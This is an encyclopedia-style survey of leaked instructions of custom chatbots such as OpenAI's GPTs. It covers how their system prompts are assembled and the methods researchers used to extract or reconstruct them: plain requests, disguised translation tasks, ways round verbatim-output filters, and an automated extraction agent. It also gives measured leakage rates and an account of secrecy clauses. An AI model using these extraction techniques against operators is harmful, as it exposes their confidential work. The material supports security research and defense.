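# Leaked instructions of custom AI assistants: app stores, prompt collections and what they show about operators' prompts

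## How custom assistants are built and published

A custom assistant is a chatbot made by giving a general language model written instructions, and sometimes files and tools, without further training. The best-known examples are OpenAI's "GPTs", which are custom versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI announced them on 6 November 2023 in *Introducing GPTs* (2023), promising that anyone could make one without writing code, and opened a store for them two months later. People who chat with a GPT normally cannot see its instructions, but many have leaked. Users and researchers have got assistants to output their instructions, and collectors have put the results online. Researchers have used these collections to study how people write prompts and to test whether models can keep them secret.

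The *system prompt* is the text that a model receives before the user's first message, including anything the platform adds. The *instructions* are the part of it that the assistant's maker wrote. A *builder* is a person or firm that makes a custom assistant and publishes it in a store. An *operator* is anyone who deploys a model to other people and writes its system prompt, which includes every builder as well as, for example, an airline that runs a support chatbot on its own website. OpenAI notes in *GPTs in ChatGPT* that a GPT works only inside ChatGPT. A company that wants an assistant in its own product has to build it through the API, OpenAI's interface for programmers.

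### The parts of a GPT

A GPT is, in essence, a form that somebody has filled in. Willison (2023), in *Exploring GPTs*, a developer's notes from nine days after the launch, called it a "named configuration" of ChatGPT, and the description still fits. The fields that users see are the name, a short description and the conversation starters, which are sample questions that a newcomer can click. Behind them, according to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, come the fields that make the assistant behave as it does:

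- Instructions tell the model what to do, how to respond and what to avoid, and they apply to every conversation.
- Knowledge consists of files that the model can consult, up to 20 of them at up to 512 MB each.
- Capabilities are built-in tools such as web search, image generation and a facility for running code.
- Apps and actions connect the GPT to outside services. Apps use services that the user has already connected, while actions call an API that the builder specifies. A GPT can have one or the other but not both.

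OpenAI advises builders to keep rules, tone and workflow in the instructions and to use the files only for reference material. A builder who follows this advice puts nearly everything distinctive about the assistant's behavior in a single text.

Custom assistants vary a good deal in how much they depend on their instructions. Willison's favourite of his GPTs for practical use explained the jargon in any passage a user pasted in. It had no files or outside connections, only a short paragraph of instructions, so anyone who obtained that paragraph would have had the whole assistant. He described it as "effectively a bookmarked system prompt". Another of his GPTs answered questions by querying a live database through an action, and its instructions would be of little use to someone copying it without the database. The same must be true of Consensus, one of the first assistants that OpenAI featured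 in its store, which searches 200 million academic papers.

Builders can type a GPT's instructions into the form themselves or describe what they want to a second chatbot, which drafts the GPT for them. Willison found that this chatbot did nothing except fill in the form. When he asked it for a logo, it also replaced his carefully worded instructions for an image assistant with its own version. The new text worked, but he could not get the original back. He also recovered the chatbot's system prompt, which directed it to take builders through a set list of topics, including the assistant's role and goal, its constraints and its "personalization". Leaked instructions may therefore contain a model's phrasing of a builder's wishes, in a layout that OpenAI chose, so they are not always reliable samples of how people write prompts.

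### How the system prompt is assembled

In ChatGPT, the model receives a standard opening before the builder's instructions. Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025) give this opening in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*. It tells the model that it is a "GPT", meaning a version of ChatGPT customized for a specific use, that a user created it, and what its name is. Wu and colleagues credit these words to the drafting chatbot. More likely, the platform itself adds them to every builder's text, because the instructions that the chatbot drafted for Willison begin quite differently (one starts "This GPT, named Add a Walrus").

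The user's message comes after all this. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) uses the example of someone who asks for help with a mind map: the request goes to the GPT, and the model works on it under the guidance of the builder's instructions. In symbols,

r = f(p + q)

where f is the model, p the system prompt, q the user's message and r the reply. The plus sign means that the platform joins the two texts end to end. As a conversation goes on, the earlier messages and replies join the input as well, so the reply to a third message is

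r₃ = f(p + q₁ + r₁ + q₂ + r₂ + q₃)

with p at the front every time. Search results and passages from the builder's files enter the same sequence when the model calls for them.

The model treats p and q as one text because it has only one input. A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and produces a continuation, one token at a time. It has no separate place for confidential material. Platforms do mark where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins, and developers train models to give the system prompt priority. But the marks are themselves tokens in the sequence, and the priority is a learned tendency that can fail. Wu and colleagues describe the instructions as static, hidden and not editable by users, but add that text in the conversation can override their effect without changing their wording. Leaks are possible for the same reason, since the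 model composes its reply from text that includes p and can copy from it much as it can quote the user's question.

According to OpenAI, GPTs do not draw on a user's saved memories, personal settings or earlier conversations, so the builder's part of p in the formula is the same for every user until the builder edits it. One successful extraction therefore exposes the instructions that apply to all users. But f can change while p stays the same, because when OpenAI withdraws a model, it switches the GPTs that used it to a similar current one. An assistant that revealed its instructions last year may not reveal them this year, or the reverse, even if its builder has changed nothing.

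An invented example may make the division clearer. A wine merchant publishes an assistant called Cellar Guide and fills in the form as follows.

| Part | Content | Can the user see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Cellar Guide | Yes |
| Description | Finds a wine for any meal | Yes |
| Conversation starter | What goes with roast lamb? | Yes |
| Platform's opening | A statement that the model is a GPT with the name Cellar Guide | No |
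| Instructions | Suggest three wines for the dish. Recommend the house label first whenever it is a reasonable match. | No |
| Knowledge | The merchant's stock list | Only what the model draws from it |

When a visitor clicks the sample question, it becomes q, while p contains the platform's opening and the merchant's two sentences. The reply lists the house red first, then two other bottles. The visitor cannot tell from the screen whether the house red came first on merit or because the merchant asked for it. The merchant cannot tell either, because OpenAI does not show builders the conversations that users have with their GPTs.

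The item in the last row of the table is less secure than it looks. *Opening A Pandora's Box* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a security analysis from Purdue University, compared the builder's configuration screen with the user's chat screen and traced what could pass between them. It found that users could download a builder's files if the GPT's code-running tool was switched on. A merchant who kept supplier prices in the stock list could have exposed those prices as well as the rule about the house label.

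### Who may read the instructions

The platform hides the instructions by design. In the public store, ordinary users can see an assistant's name, description and sample questions, but they have no button for viewing the instructions. Builders can still publish them elsewhere, as Willison did in his post for several of his GPTs.

The arrangement is looser inside companies and universities, where a GPT's owner can decide which colleagues see its instructions. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* lists three levels of permission for sharing a GPT with colleagues. "Can chat" lets them use it, "Can view settings" lets them look at its configuration, and "Can edit" lets them change it.

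Google took a more open approach with Gems, the equivalent of GPTs in its Gemini chatbot. It introduced sharing in September 2025, modelled on Google Drive. According to *Introducing Gems sharing in the Gemini app, including admin controls* (2025), people who receive a Gem can use, edit or copy it. Anyone who can edit or copy a Gem can read its instructions without having to extract them. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills* that Google is now replacing Gems with skills, packages of instructions and reference files that the model loads for a particular task, and that recipients can review a shared skill before installing it.

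These differences partly explain why work on leaked instructions has concentrated on OpenAI's store. The store offered the public a very large number of assistants whose instructions users were not supposed to read.

### The store from opening to retirement

OpenAI first promised the GPT Store for November 2023 but opened it in January 2024. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI launches GPT Store to let users share custom chatbots* (2024) covered the launch on 11 January. Tao and colleagues reported before the opening that more than 30,000 public GPTs were already online.

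OpenAI gave a much larger figure in *Introducing the GPT Store*, where it wrote that users had created over three million GPTs in two months. That total includes private experiments and GPTs that only colleagues could open, and OpenAI did not say how many were in the store. Wu and colleagues still gave the figure as three million in late 2025. Since people had kept creating GPTs in the meantime, they were probably repeating the launch figure rather than reporting a new count.

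To get a GPT listed in the store, a builder had to save it for "Everyone", verify a name or website, and comply with OpenAI's usage policies, which the company enforced through human and automated review. GPTs shared with anyone who had the link were not listed. A GPT with actions also needed a privacy policy. Builders did not have to show their instructions to users. The store ranked GPTs on leaderboards, and OpenAI announced a programme to pay builders in the United States based on how much people used their GPTs. The prospect of payment gave builders a commercial reason to care who could read and copy a successful GPT's instructions. At first only paying customers could use the store, but OpenAI later opened GPTs to all signed-in ChatGPT users.

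OpenAI is phasing out custom GPTs. Personal ChatGPT accounts, including paid ones, can no longer create or publish them. This restriction was in force by 18 August 2026, when a user quoted it in *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), a post on OpenAI's community forum. On 11 September, the company announced in *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* that it planned to retire custom GPTs and move builders to plugins, which combine reusable instructions with files and connected apps. Most Enterprise workspaces lost the ability to create GPTs on 26 October. As of 6 December 2026, existing GPTs still run, and the standard retirement date is 11 December.

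Workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, keep their GPTs longer, until 28 February 2027, as do Enterprise workspaces for which OpenAI has approved a deferral. OpenAI originally set the deferral date at 11 February. Comms With AI's guide *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*, whose writer rechecked the vendors' pages on 4 December, confirms the later date.

Google's timetable for replacing Gems with skills overlaps with OpenAI's. Citing a post on Google's Workspace blog, McNeal (2026) reported in *Google maps out transition plan to replace Gemini Gems with Skills* that skills would begin to arrive in October and that Gems would move to the settings panel on 17 November. According to Siddiqui, Gems on personal accounts became read-only that day.

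| Product and type of account | End date, as of 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPTs, standard date | 11 December 2026 |
| GPTs, FedRAMP workspaces and approved Enterprise deferrals | 28 February 2027 |
| Gems, personal accounts | 17 December 2026 |
| Gems, business and enterprise accounts | No sooner than 1 March 2027 |
| Gems, education accounts | No sooner than 1 June 2027 |

The standard retirement date may not apply to every GPT. The retirement affects every ChatGPT plan, but OpenAI wrote its detailed schedule for Enterprise workspaces and tells other customers to follow the notice in their own account. A public GPT's schedule depends on where its builder made it. According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, a GPT from an affected Enterprise workspace follows that workspace's schedule even when someone outside the workspace opens it from a free account. If the builder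 turns the GPT into a plugin, that person may not have access to the plugin.

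## How hidden instructions are recovered and checked

Someone who wants a custom assistant's instructions can usually learn about them only from its replies in the chat. A reply that looks like a system prompt may be the builder's exact text, a paraphrase or an invention, and finding out which can take more work than getting the reply.

### Routes by which instructions get out

*Extraction* means getting a model to output its system prompt word for word or nearly so. *Reconstruction* means using the assistant's ordinary answers to write a text that works like the hidden prompt. Some definitions of a leak cover both. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) counts a text as leaked if it is verbatim, nearly verbatim or equivalent in meaning, so a text can count as leaked even if it contains none of the builder's sentences.

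The simplest way to extract a prompt is to ask for it. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, wrote five short requests by hand that recovered most of the prompts they used while developing their method. They then had GPT-4 paraphrase the five into a hundred more. Running the whole set against one prompt cost less than a dollar. Models often summarize their instructions instead of repeating them, so *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* uses requests that explicitly call for the original wording. Replies can also break off early. Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, got some replies that contained only the platform's standard opening, and found that asking again could produce the rest.

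Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Just Ask* that a plain request also worked on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code passes parts of a job to subagents, each with its own system prompt. The main agent disclosed its prompt at once. The subagents refused at first, but disclosed theirs after the researchers told the main agent to use an extraction strategy on them. The five prompts totalled 6,973 tokens.

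If a plain request for the instructions fails, a request disguised as another task may succeed. The user asks for a routine task, such as a translation or a spelling check, that requires the model to include the instructions in its reply. Microsoft had given its Bing Chat assistant a *secrecy clause*, a sentence telling it not to reveal its instructions. Zhang and colleagues failed to extract the instructions with a request in English, but the same attack worked when they asked for the text in Japanese. They suspected that Microsoft was filtering out replies that contained the prompt's exact words.

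To see how much such a filter helps, they built one that returned a blank whenever a reply shared five consecutive words with the prompt. Plain extraction fell to zero on all three models they tested, including GPT-4. They then asked other models to output the prompt in an altered form that a reader could easily reverse. The largest Llama-2 model still revealed 68% to 80% of its prompts, depending on the set. Alpaca-7B, a much smaller model, revealed almost none because it could not carry out the alteration.

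Disguising a request for hidden instructions does not always make it more successful. *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared open and disguised requests on ten models. Disguising the request raised the share of prompts recovered in full from 2% to 37% on Llama-2-7B, but lowered it from 79% to 65% on an early version of GPT-4.

Both kinds of request fail on some assistants, and for these *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* describes an attempt to reconstruct the instructions. The researchers asked each assistant what it did and how, then asked it to help write a prompt for a chatbot with the same features. The answer is the model's guess at a prompt that would produce such behavior, and it may or may not draw on the real instructions.

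A second model can also be trained to guess a hidden prompt from an assistant's outputs alone. Zheng and colleagues tried this on Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, two programming assistants whose prompts are public in their source code. The guesses scored 0.57 for Gemini CLI and 0.31 for Codex CLI on a scale of similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical. The texts their own system got by questioning the assistants scored 0.87 and 0.67.

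The remaining route bypasses the model, so no secrecy clause can prevent it. In 2023, Yu and colleagues found that OpenAI's interface returned more information about a GPT than its page displayed, including the names and sizes of the builder's files and the descriptions of any outside services the builder had connected. Knowing a file's name made it easier to ask the assistant for that file. The researchers told OpenAI before they published, and by the time they wrote their paper, direct queries no longer returned the data. But *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* later reported obtaining descriptions of connected services by recording the traffic between the browser and OpenAI's servers.

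Installed software can leak its prompts in a similar way. Zheng and colleagues used Claude Code prompts that a group called Piebald AI had extracted from the program package. A prompt recovered this way has an advantage over one obtained through chat, because it comes directly from the software and not from a model's reply, which may be rephrased or invented.

### Why models comply

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) attributes successful attacks to models not reliably ranking the system prompt above the user's message. This explains how a user can override a secrecy clause, but not how a model can reproduce hundreds of words exactly or why some prompts leak more readily than others.

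Liang and colleagues proposed two answers. One is familiarity: a model more easily repeats text of a kind it already finds predictable. They measured this by *perplexity*,

PPL = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P_N)^(1/N)

where N is the number of tokens in the text and P₁, P₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to each token in turn. A perplexity of 40 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. Low perplexity therefore means familiar text.

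On two small models, Phi-1.5B and Llama-2-7B, prompts with low perplexity tended to leak more. The researchers then ran a stronger test by rewriting prompts to change their perplexity. The originals had an average perplexity of about 38, and Llama-2 leaked 37% of them in full. When rewriting lowered the average to 24, it leaked 67%, as the hypothesis predicts. But raising the average to 52 also increased leakage, to 59%.

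Liang and colleagues suggest that the rewritten prompts were familiar to Llama-2 because a language model had produced them. This is hard to reconcile with their own measure, by which the prompts had become less familiar. Perhaps text rewritten by a model leaks easily regardless of its perplexity. Familiarity as they defined it explains at most part of the leakage.

Their other answer is direct copying. As a model produces each new token, components called attention heads give weights to the earlier tokens, and the weights determine how much each one influences the result. For every head, the researchers took the weight that linked each token of the prompt to the same token in the reply, and combined these weights into one score:

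α = (a₁ × a₂ × … × a_N)^(1/N)

A single weight near zero lowers this score, so a head scores high only if it follows the prompt closely from beginning to end. In three successful extractions, eight to ten heads had unusually high scores, while none did in three failed ones. The same heads stood out for different prompts, which suggests that the model learned to copy during its original training and that certain requests trigger the copying.

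Six cases are few, and a model that repeats a text exactly must be copying it somehow, so the finding is better evidence of where the copying happens than of why it starts. Liang and colleagues mention that disabling these heads might stop leaks, but they did not test this. They did add a fake prompt to the real one as a decoy, and full recovery on Llama-2 fell from 37% to 9%. The model was still copying, but the attention pattern now ran from the decoy to the reply.

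Later work supports the focus on attention, but it has not repeated these tests. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, asked why secrecy clauses fail. They combined 10 prompts, 100 secrecy clauses and 200 extraction requests into 200,000 trials on each of three models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For each trial they calculated

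DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

where A_def is the average attention that the reply gives to the secrecy clause and A_adv is the average attention that it gives to the request. The ratio tended to be lower when an extraction succeeded, and the difference was already there at the first token of the reply. The request started with only a slight advantage in the model's raw scores. The next step of the calculation, which exponentiates the scores and turns them into shares, made the advantage much larger.

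This describes the competing effects of the secrecy clause and the request, which are separate from the copying heads. Yang and colleagues did not test familiarity. They also trained a short sequence of numbers that draws the model's attention back to the secrecy clause when placed after it. The sequence reduced leaks about as well as the best existing defences. However, the same training directly rewarded refusals, so this result does not prove that the change in attention reduced the leaks.

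They also retested four defences, including the decoy, that Liang and colleagues had derived from their two explanations. All four did poorly against newer attacks, with leakage scores from 5.3 to 7.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. The best alternatives, which replace the written prompt with learned numbers, mostly scored close to 1.

Liang and colleagues also found that long prompts are harder to recover whole, even though more fragments of them leak. This simpler finding has held up better, since *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that extraction gets worse as prompts become longer and more structured. The evidence on the causes comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the same tests on the models behind its store, because their weights are not public.

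### Repeating the extraction

A model asked for its system prompt can invent a plausible one. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by comparing many extractions of the same prompt, reasoning that copies of a real text should agree more than inventions would. They trained a small language model on 16,000 extractions to estimate how much of the true prompt each one contained, based on its agreement with the others. On most of the models they examined, extractions with high estimates were correct more than 90% of the time.

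*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* applied the idea to GPTs in the store. As a quick first check, the researchers counted a reply as valid only if it included the platform's standard opening. This filters out refusals and loose summaries, but passing it is weak evidence of authenticity because the opening was already well known and some of the requests quoted part of it.

The researchers checked the recovered instructions mainly by repeating the extraction. They took 500 random GPTs whose instructions had been recovered with plain requests, and extracted each one's instructions three times with differently worded requests. For 80.5% of these GPTs, the three texts were on average more than 90% similar in both wording and meaning. The researchers read the rest and found mostly harmless differences. For example, some replies included OpenAI's descriptions of its built-in tools along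 with the builder's text, and others had small changes such as "user" for "users".

Among the GPTs that had resisted plain requests, they found some that disclosed most of their instructions but left out the secrecy clause. If an assistant leaves out the same sentence every time, repeated extractions will match but still be incomplete.

### Comparing the answers of a copy

Researchers can also check a recovered text by using it to build a copy of the assistant, called a *shadow assistant*. If the recovered instructions are right, the copy should answer as the original does. The test needs a baseline, because a model gives somewhat different answers to the same question each time. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* therefore compared two sets of the original's answers with each other, and compared the original's answers with the copy's.

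The researchers built 50 shadow assistants in this way. They drew the instructions from 217 texts they had extracted by manually refining their requests, so the sample represents difficult cases rather than GPTs in general. They gave each shadow assistant the original's name and description, then asked both assistants the sample questions from the original's welcome page. They ran a similar comparison for reconstructed instructions.

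| Source of the copy's instructions | Measure | Original compared with itself | Original compared with copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Meaning | 0.825 | 0.814 |
| Extraction | Wording | 0.253 | 0.241 |
| Reconstruction | Meaning | 0.808 | 0.768 |
| Reconstruction | Wording | 0.321 | 0.205 |

Copies built from extracted text matched the originals almost as closely as the originals matched themselves. Reconstruction did worse, especially in wording, and the researchers later discarded about half of the reconstructed texts as too poor.

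The scores for meaning warrant caution because the average of 0.768 includes the discarded texts. A copy with quite inaccurate instructions can apparently still score well. All the copies had the original's name and description, which may contain most of the information needed to answer a sample question. A copy with only the name and description would have been a useful control, but the paper reports none.

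Sample questions are also an easy test to pass. A copy of Cellar Guide, the invented wine assistant, could lack the rule about the house label and still suggest three sensible wines for roast lamb. Its answers would be close in meaning to the original's, even though it lacked the rule that mattered most to the merchant.

### Stable texts and authentic texts

Repeated extraction shows that a text is *stable*, meaning that the assistant keeps producing it. A text is *authentic* if it is the operator's real prompt. Stability is good evidence of authenticity only if false texts tend to vary, and they might not. A builder may have planted a decoy of the kind that Liang and colleagues tested, which the model will copy as faithfully as it would the real prompt. A model may also have learned in training to describe itself in a certain way, and will then do so whenever anyone asks about its instructions.

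Agreement between repeated extractions is also stronger evidence of a hidden prompt when one was likely to exist in the first place. Suppose, with invented figures, that repeated extractions agree for 90% of models that have a hidden prompt and 30% of models that don't. If 90 out of 100 models have one, extractions will agree for 81 of them and for 3 of the others, so 96% of the models with matching extractions will have a hidden prompt. If only 10 have one, extractions will agree for 9 of them and for 27 of the others, and the share falls to 25%. Zhang and colleagues measured their high precision on prompts they had set themselves. They considered it generally impossible to verify an extraction from a commercial product.

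The question of whether a prompt existed at all matters most for *Just Ask*, which Zheng and colleagues released in January 2026 and which reports successful recovery from all 41 models tested. They built an agent that chooses among 14 techniques for single messages and 14 patterns for longer conversations. It ranks each technique by

r + c√(ln N / n)

where r is the technique's success rate so far, n is how often the agent has used it, N is the total number of attempts and c is a constant. The second term favours techniques that the agent has seldom tried.

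Since the true prompts were mostly unknown, Zheng and colleagues defined success by a consistency score. Half of the score measures whether the agent gets texts with similar meanings when it repeats a technique, and the other half measures whether it gets them when it uses different techniques. A score of 0.7 or more counted as a recovery. They chose this threshold after looking at the scores, and one model passed with 0.715. At a threshold of 0.8, 73% of the models would have passed, and at 0.85, 46%.

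The agent reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers a single interface to many companies' models. A programmer who calls a model this way normally supplies the system prompt and can leave it empty. The company that runs the model may or may not add hidden text of its own. Of the 41 models, 23 were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and 6 more were community-modified versions. Zheng and colleagues do not report testing whether any particular model had a hidden prompt to recover.

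There is good reason to doubt that all the recovered texts are real system prompts. The researchers graded only one, from xAI's Grok, as verbatim, and 68% as containing little beyond a basic identity and general principles about being helpful, honest and harmless. A model trained on those principles could recite them without a system prompt. The researchers counted as recoveries both a text from Claude Opus 4.5, which denied having a verbatim document, and a template from GPT-5.2-codex, which the model presented as fictional.

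Eleven of the models named the wrong developer. Step3, made by the Chinese company StepFun, named OpenAI or DeepSeek as its developer and still passed with a score of 0.770. StepFun probably didn't write that in a system prompt. Zheng and colleagues blame training data that contained other companies' model outputs. If a model's account of its maker came from training, the rest of its account may have too.

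The paper also reports checks against known prompts. The text recovered from Grok had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt that xAI had published, and the text from one of Claude Code's subagents scored 0.94 against the version in the program package. In trials with known prompts, consistency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. But a prompt existed in all of these cases, so they don't show how a model without one would score. According to the list of limitations in the paper's June 2026 revision, the score measures agreement and not accuracy for models with no public prompt.

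Anyone can test this by running one of the open-weight models with an empty system prompt, sending it the same requests and calculating the score. If the score is above 0.7, a pass is no evidence that a hidden prompt exists.

For closed products, the best evidence that a recovered prompt is genuine comes from outside the conversation. When Yang and colleagues could find an address for an assistant's developer, they wrote to ask whether the text was genuine. Otherwise, they required a request to produce the same content in at least 7 of 10 attempts and two researchers to agree that it was a leak. This is better evidence that the output is stable than that it is authentic. Published prompts also help, but they can be out of date. When Zhang and colleagues extracted Claude 3 Sonnet's prompt in several languages, the results agreed with one another but not entirely with the version an Anthropic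 employee had posted, perhaps because the company had changed the prompt since.

If none of these is possible, a single recovered rule may still be testable. Someone who had obtained Cellar Guide's instructions could ask about a range of dishes and see whether the house label came first only when it suited the food. That would support the rule, but not the merchant's exact wording.

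## How many assistants in the stores give up their instructions

Six teams have measured how many GPTs disclose their instructions, and their figures range from 80% to 99%. The teams worked between late 2023 and late 2025, and each tested between 96 and 10,000 assistants. They also differed in how hard they tried to extract the instructions and in what they counted as a leak, which makes the figures harder to compare.

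### The six counts

OpenAI publishes no full list of the GPTs in its store. The store shows the top-ranked assistants in each category and lets users search, so researchers who want a larger sample usually turn to independent directories that collect links to GPTs. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared eight directories in March 2024 and found totals from 10,000 to 798,000. One advertised 507,000 GPTs on its homepage but had only 323,000 in its categories. Without a complete list, no team could estimate what share of all the assistants in the store give up their instructions, and most teams studied assistants that were popular or easy to reach.

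Yu and colleagues made the first count in 2023. They tried up to three times to extract the instructions of each of 216 GPTs, 16 built by OpenAI and 200 by others, and succeeded with 210. Su and colleagues ran automated tests on 1,000 GPTs, and 920 leaked their instructions. Their sample favoured GPTs that could run code, analyse data or handle files, because they were studying risks connected with those features.

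For *A First Look at GPT Apps*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different team from Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito in the previous section, selected the 10,000 GPTs with the most conversations. Only 7,706 were still public when testing began in February 2024. The team plainly asked each one for its instructions and repeated the request if it failed. They then asked the remaining assistants, in English, French and Dutch, how to write a prompt for an identical GPT. In total, they obtained instructions from just under 90% of the GPTs tested. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* also tested 10,000 GPTs, but drew them from three bands of usage, so its sample included obscure assistants as well as popular ones.

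Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) came closest to a random sample in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, taking about one in twenty GPTs from an existing dataset of 349,000. In late 2025, Wu and colleagues tested only the assistants at the top of the store's own rankings.

| Study | Assistants tested | Procedure | What counted as success | Instructions recovered |
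|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, 2023 | 216: 16 by OpenAI, 200 from a directory | Up to three tries | The wanted text appeared in any of the tries | 210 (97.2%) |
| Su and colleagues, 2024 | 1,000, chosen partly for their tools | Automated requests | The team's analysis of the reply | 920 (92%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | 7,706 of the 10,000 most used | A plain request, one repeat, then a request for help with building a copy | The reply supplied a system prompt, including one written for a copy | 6,920 (89.8%) |
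| *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, tests in 2024 | 10,000 from three usage bands | Up to 10 plain tries, up to 10 disguised ones, then requests refined by hand | The reply contained the platform's standard opening | 9,893 (98.9%) |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues, 2025 | Apparently 4,648, from a sample of 14,904 | The same request to every GPT | The team marked the reply as a leak | 4,318 (92.9%) |
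| Wu and colleagues, late 2025 | 96 top-ranked GPTs | One basic request, then 12 variants on those that resisted | The GPT output its instructions as asked | 77 (80.2%) with the basic request, 93 (96.9%) with the best variant added |

The totals for the two 2025 studies are calculated from percentages in the papers. Wu and colleagues give a rate for each of eight categories, such as 66.7% for writing and 83.3% for productivity. The store displays 12 top-ranked GPTs per category, and each rate matches a whole number out of 12. These numbers add up to 77 of 96, or 80.2%, which is the overall rate the team reports. The best variant then worked on 84.2% of the remaining 19 GPTs, or 16 of them.

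The same arithmetic reveals a discrepancy in the results of Ogundoyin and colleagues. Their abstract gives 14,904 GPTs and a leakage rate of 92.20%, and the peer-reviewed version, *Unsafe by design* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025), repeats both numbers. But the category results imply that the team tested only about 4,648 GPTs, less than a third of the stated sample. In the lifestyle category, for example, 868 GPTs leaked and made up 91.66% of the total, so the total must have been 947. Over all nine categories, 4,318 GPTs leaked, or 92.90%, which is the figure in the body of the paper. The shortfall comes from GPTs that the store had filed under "Other" or under no category. These must make up more than 10,000 of the 14,904, yet the percentages imply that the team tested only 200 of each kind. Proper weighting would hardly change the result, since these GPTs leaked at about the same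 rate as the rest.

Results for builders' files vary far more between teams than results for instructions. Yu and colleagues obtained files in all 24 of their attempts. Su and colleagues found 412 cases among their 1,000 GPTs. Zhang and colleagues got the file names from 88% of the 2,638 GPTs that had files, but the contents from only 12.7%, a difference they attributed to problems on OpenAI's side. Wu and colleagues got details of all 24 files that they found in five top-ranked GPTs. Part of the variation comes from how the teams define a leak. Yu and colleagues, for example, counted a reply that offered the first 50 lines of a long file as a success.

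### Three stages against 10,000 assistants

*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* has the most detailed procedure of the six. The researchers listed 100,000 GPTs in June 2024 and divided them into those with more than 1,000 conversations, those with 100 to 1,000, and those with fewer than 100. They sampled 10,000 from the three groups and tested them from July to October.

In the first stage, a script openly asked each GPT for its instructions, stopping when a reply contained the platform's standard opening or after ten tries. If this failed, the script began a second stage, in which it disguised the request as some other task. If that also failed, the researchers adapted the disguised requests by hand to the GPT's replies. For the GPTs that still had not revealed their instructions, the researchers tried to reconstruct the instructions from the GPTs' descriptions of their own work.

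| Stage | GPTs entering | Successes | GPTs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 10,000 | 9,515 | 485 |
| Disguised requests, automatic | 485 | 161 | 324 |
| Disguised requests, refined by hand | 324 | 217 | 107 |
| Reconstruction | 107 | 54 | 53 |

The first three rows add up to 9,893 GPTs (9,515 + 161 + 217), or 98.9%. The paper's figure is 98.8%, apparently because the researchers rounded 95.15% down to 95.1% and 3.78% down to 3.7% before adding them. The 54 reconstructions don't belong in that total because they are not the builders' own text.

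At the second stage, the script used disguised requests and obtained the instructions of a third of the GPTs it tried. Working by hand, the researchers then obtained the instructions of two thirds of the GPTs on which the script had failed. They noticed that some well-protected assistants refused a disguised request at the start of a conversation but complied when it came after an unrelated task. An automated count with a fixed list of requests therefore gives a lower limit on how many assistants would give up their instructions to a patient person.

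The count may also be slightly too high, because a reply containing only the standard opening would have passed as a success. This probably happened in few of the 9,893 cases, because repeated extractions agreed closely.

### Secrecy clauses

A builder's main protection is a clause telling the assistant to keep its instructions secret. Outside the store, a company can have a second model check each reply before the user sees it. The GPT Store offers no such check, as one builder pointed out in a discussion they started on OpenAI's forum (Forward Thinking, 2024, *GPT-4o Broken Security*).

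*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* used a language model to search the recovered instructions for secrecy clauses and found them in 2,157 GPTs. Plain requests extracted the instructions from 77.5% of these. The paper's summary gives this figure for GPTs with only a "simple" clause, but the paper's counts show that it applies to all 2,157.

Of the 2,157 GPTs with a clause, 77.5% (1,672) leaked their instructions, which leaves 485. That is exactly the number of GPTs that withheld their instructions in the first stage, so the researchers must have classed all of those as having a clause. All 7,843 GPTs without a clause must therefore have leaked their instructions within ten plain requests. Clauses evidently give some protection.

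These clauses give little protection, however. Of the 2,157 GPTs with a clause, 22.5% withstood the plain requests, 5% also withstood the disguised ones, and 2.5% withstood every request. If the wine merchant with the invented Cellar Guide assistant had added a typical clause, the rule about the house label would have had slightly more than a one in five chance of staying secret from a script that makes plain requests, and about a one in twenty chance of staying secret from a determined person.

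Even these odds may be too favourable. The 53 GPTs that resisted to the end were counted as having a clause, though nobody outside saw their instructions, and the researchers had only a guess at the text of the 54 reconstructed ones. Leaving out all 107 raises the share of clauses that failed at the first stage to 1,672 of 2,050, or 82%. Any assistants that disclosed everything except their clause at the first stage would have been counted as having none, and correcting this would raise the failure rate further.

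#### Which clauses did better

The researchers compared the clauses from GPTs that gave up their instructions at different stages. The GPTs that held out longer tended to have longer clauses, both in absolute terms and as a share of the instructions, although the total length of the instructions was similar.

- GPTs that fell to plain requests typically had a bare prohibition, which told the model never to write out its instructions and gave no further guidance.
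- GPTs that fell to the automated disguised requests had clauses that also listed examples of requests to refuse, and prescribed a fixed reply to them.
- GPTs that fell only to requests refined by hand often had clauses that described suspicious behavior in general as well, and told the model to give the fixed reply to anything outside the assistant's subject.

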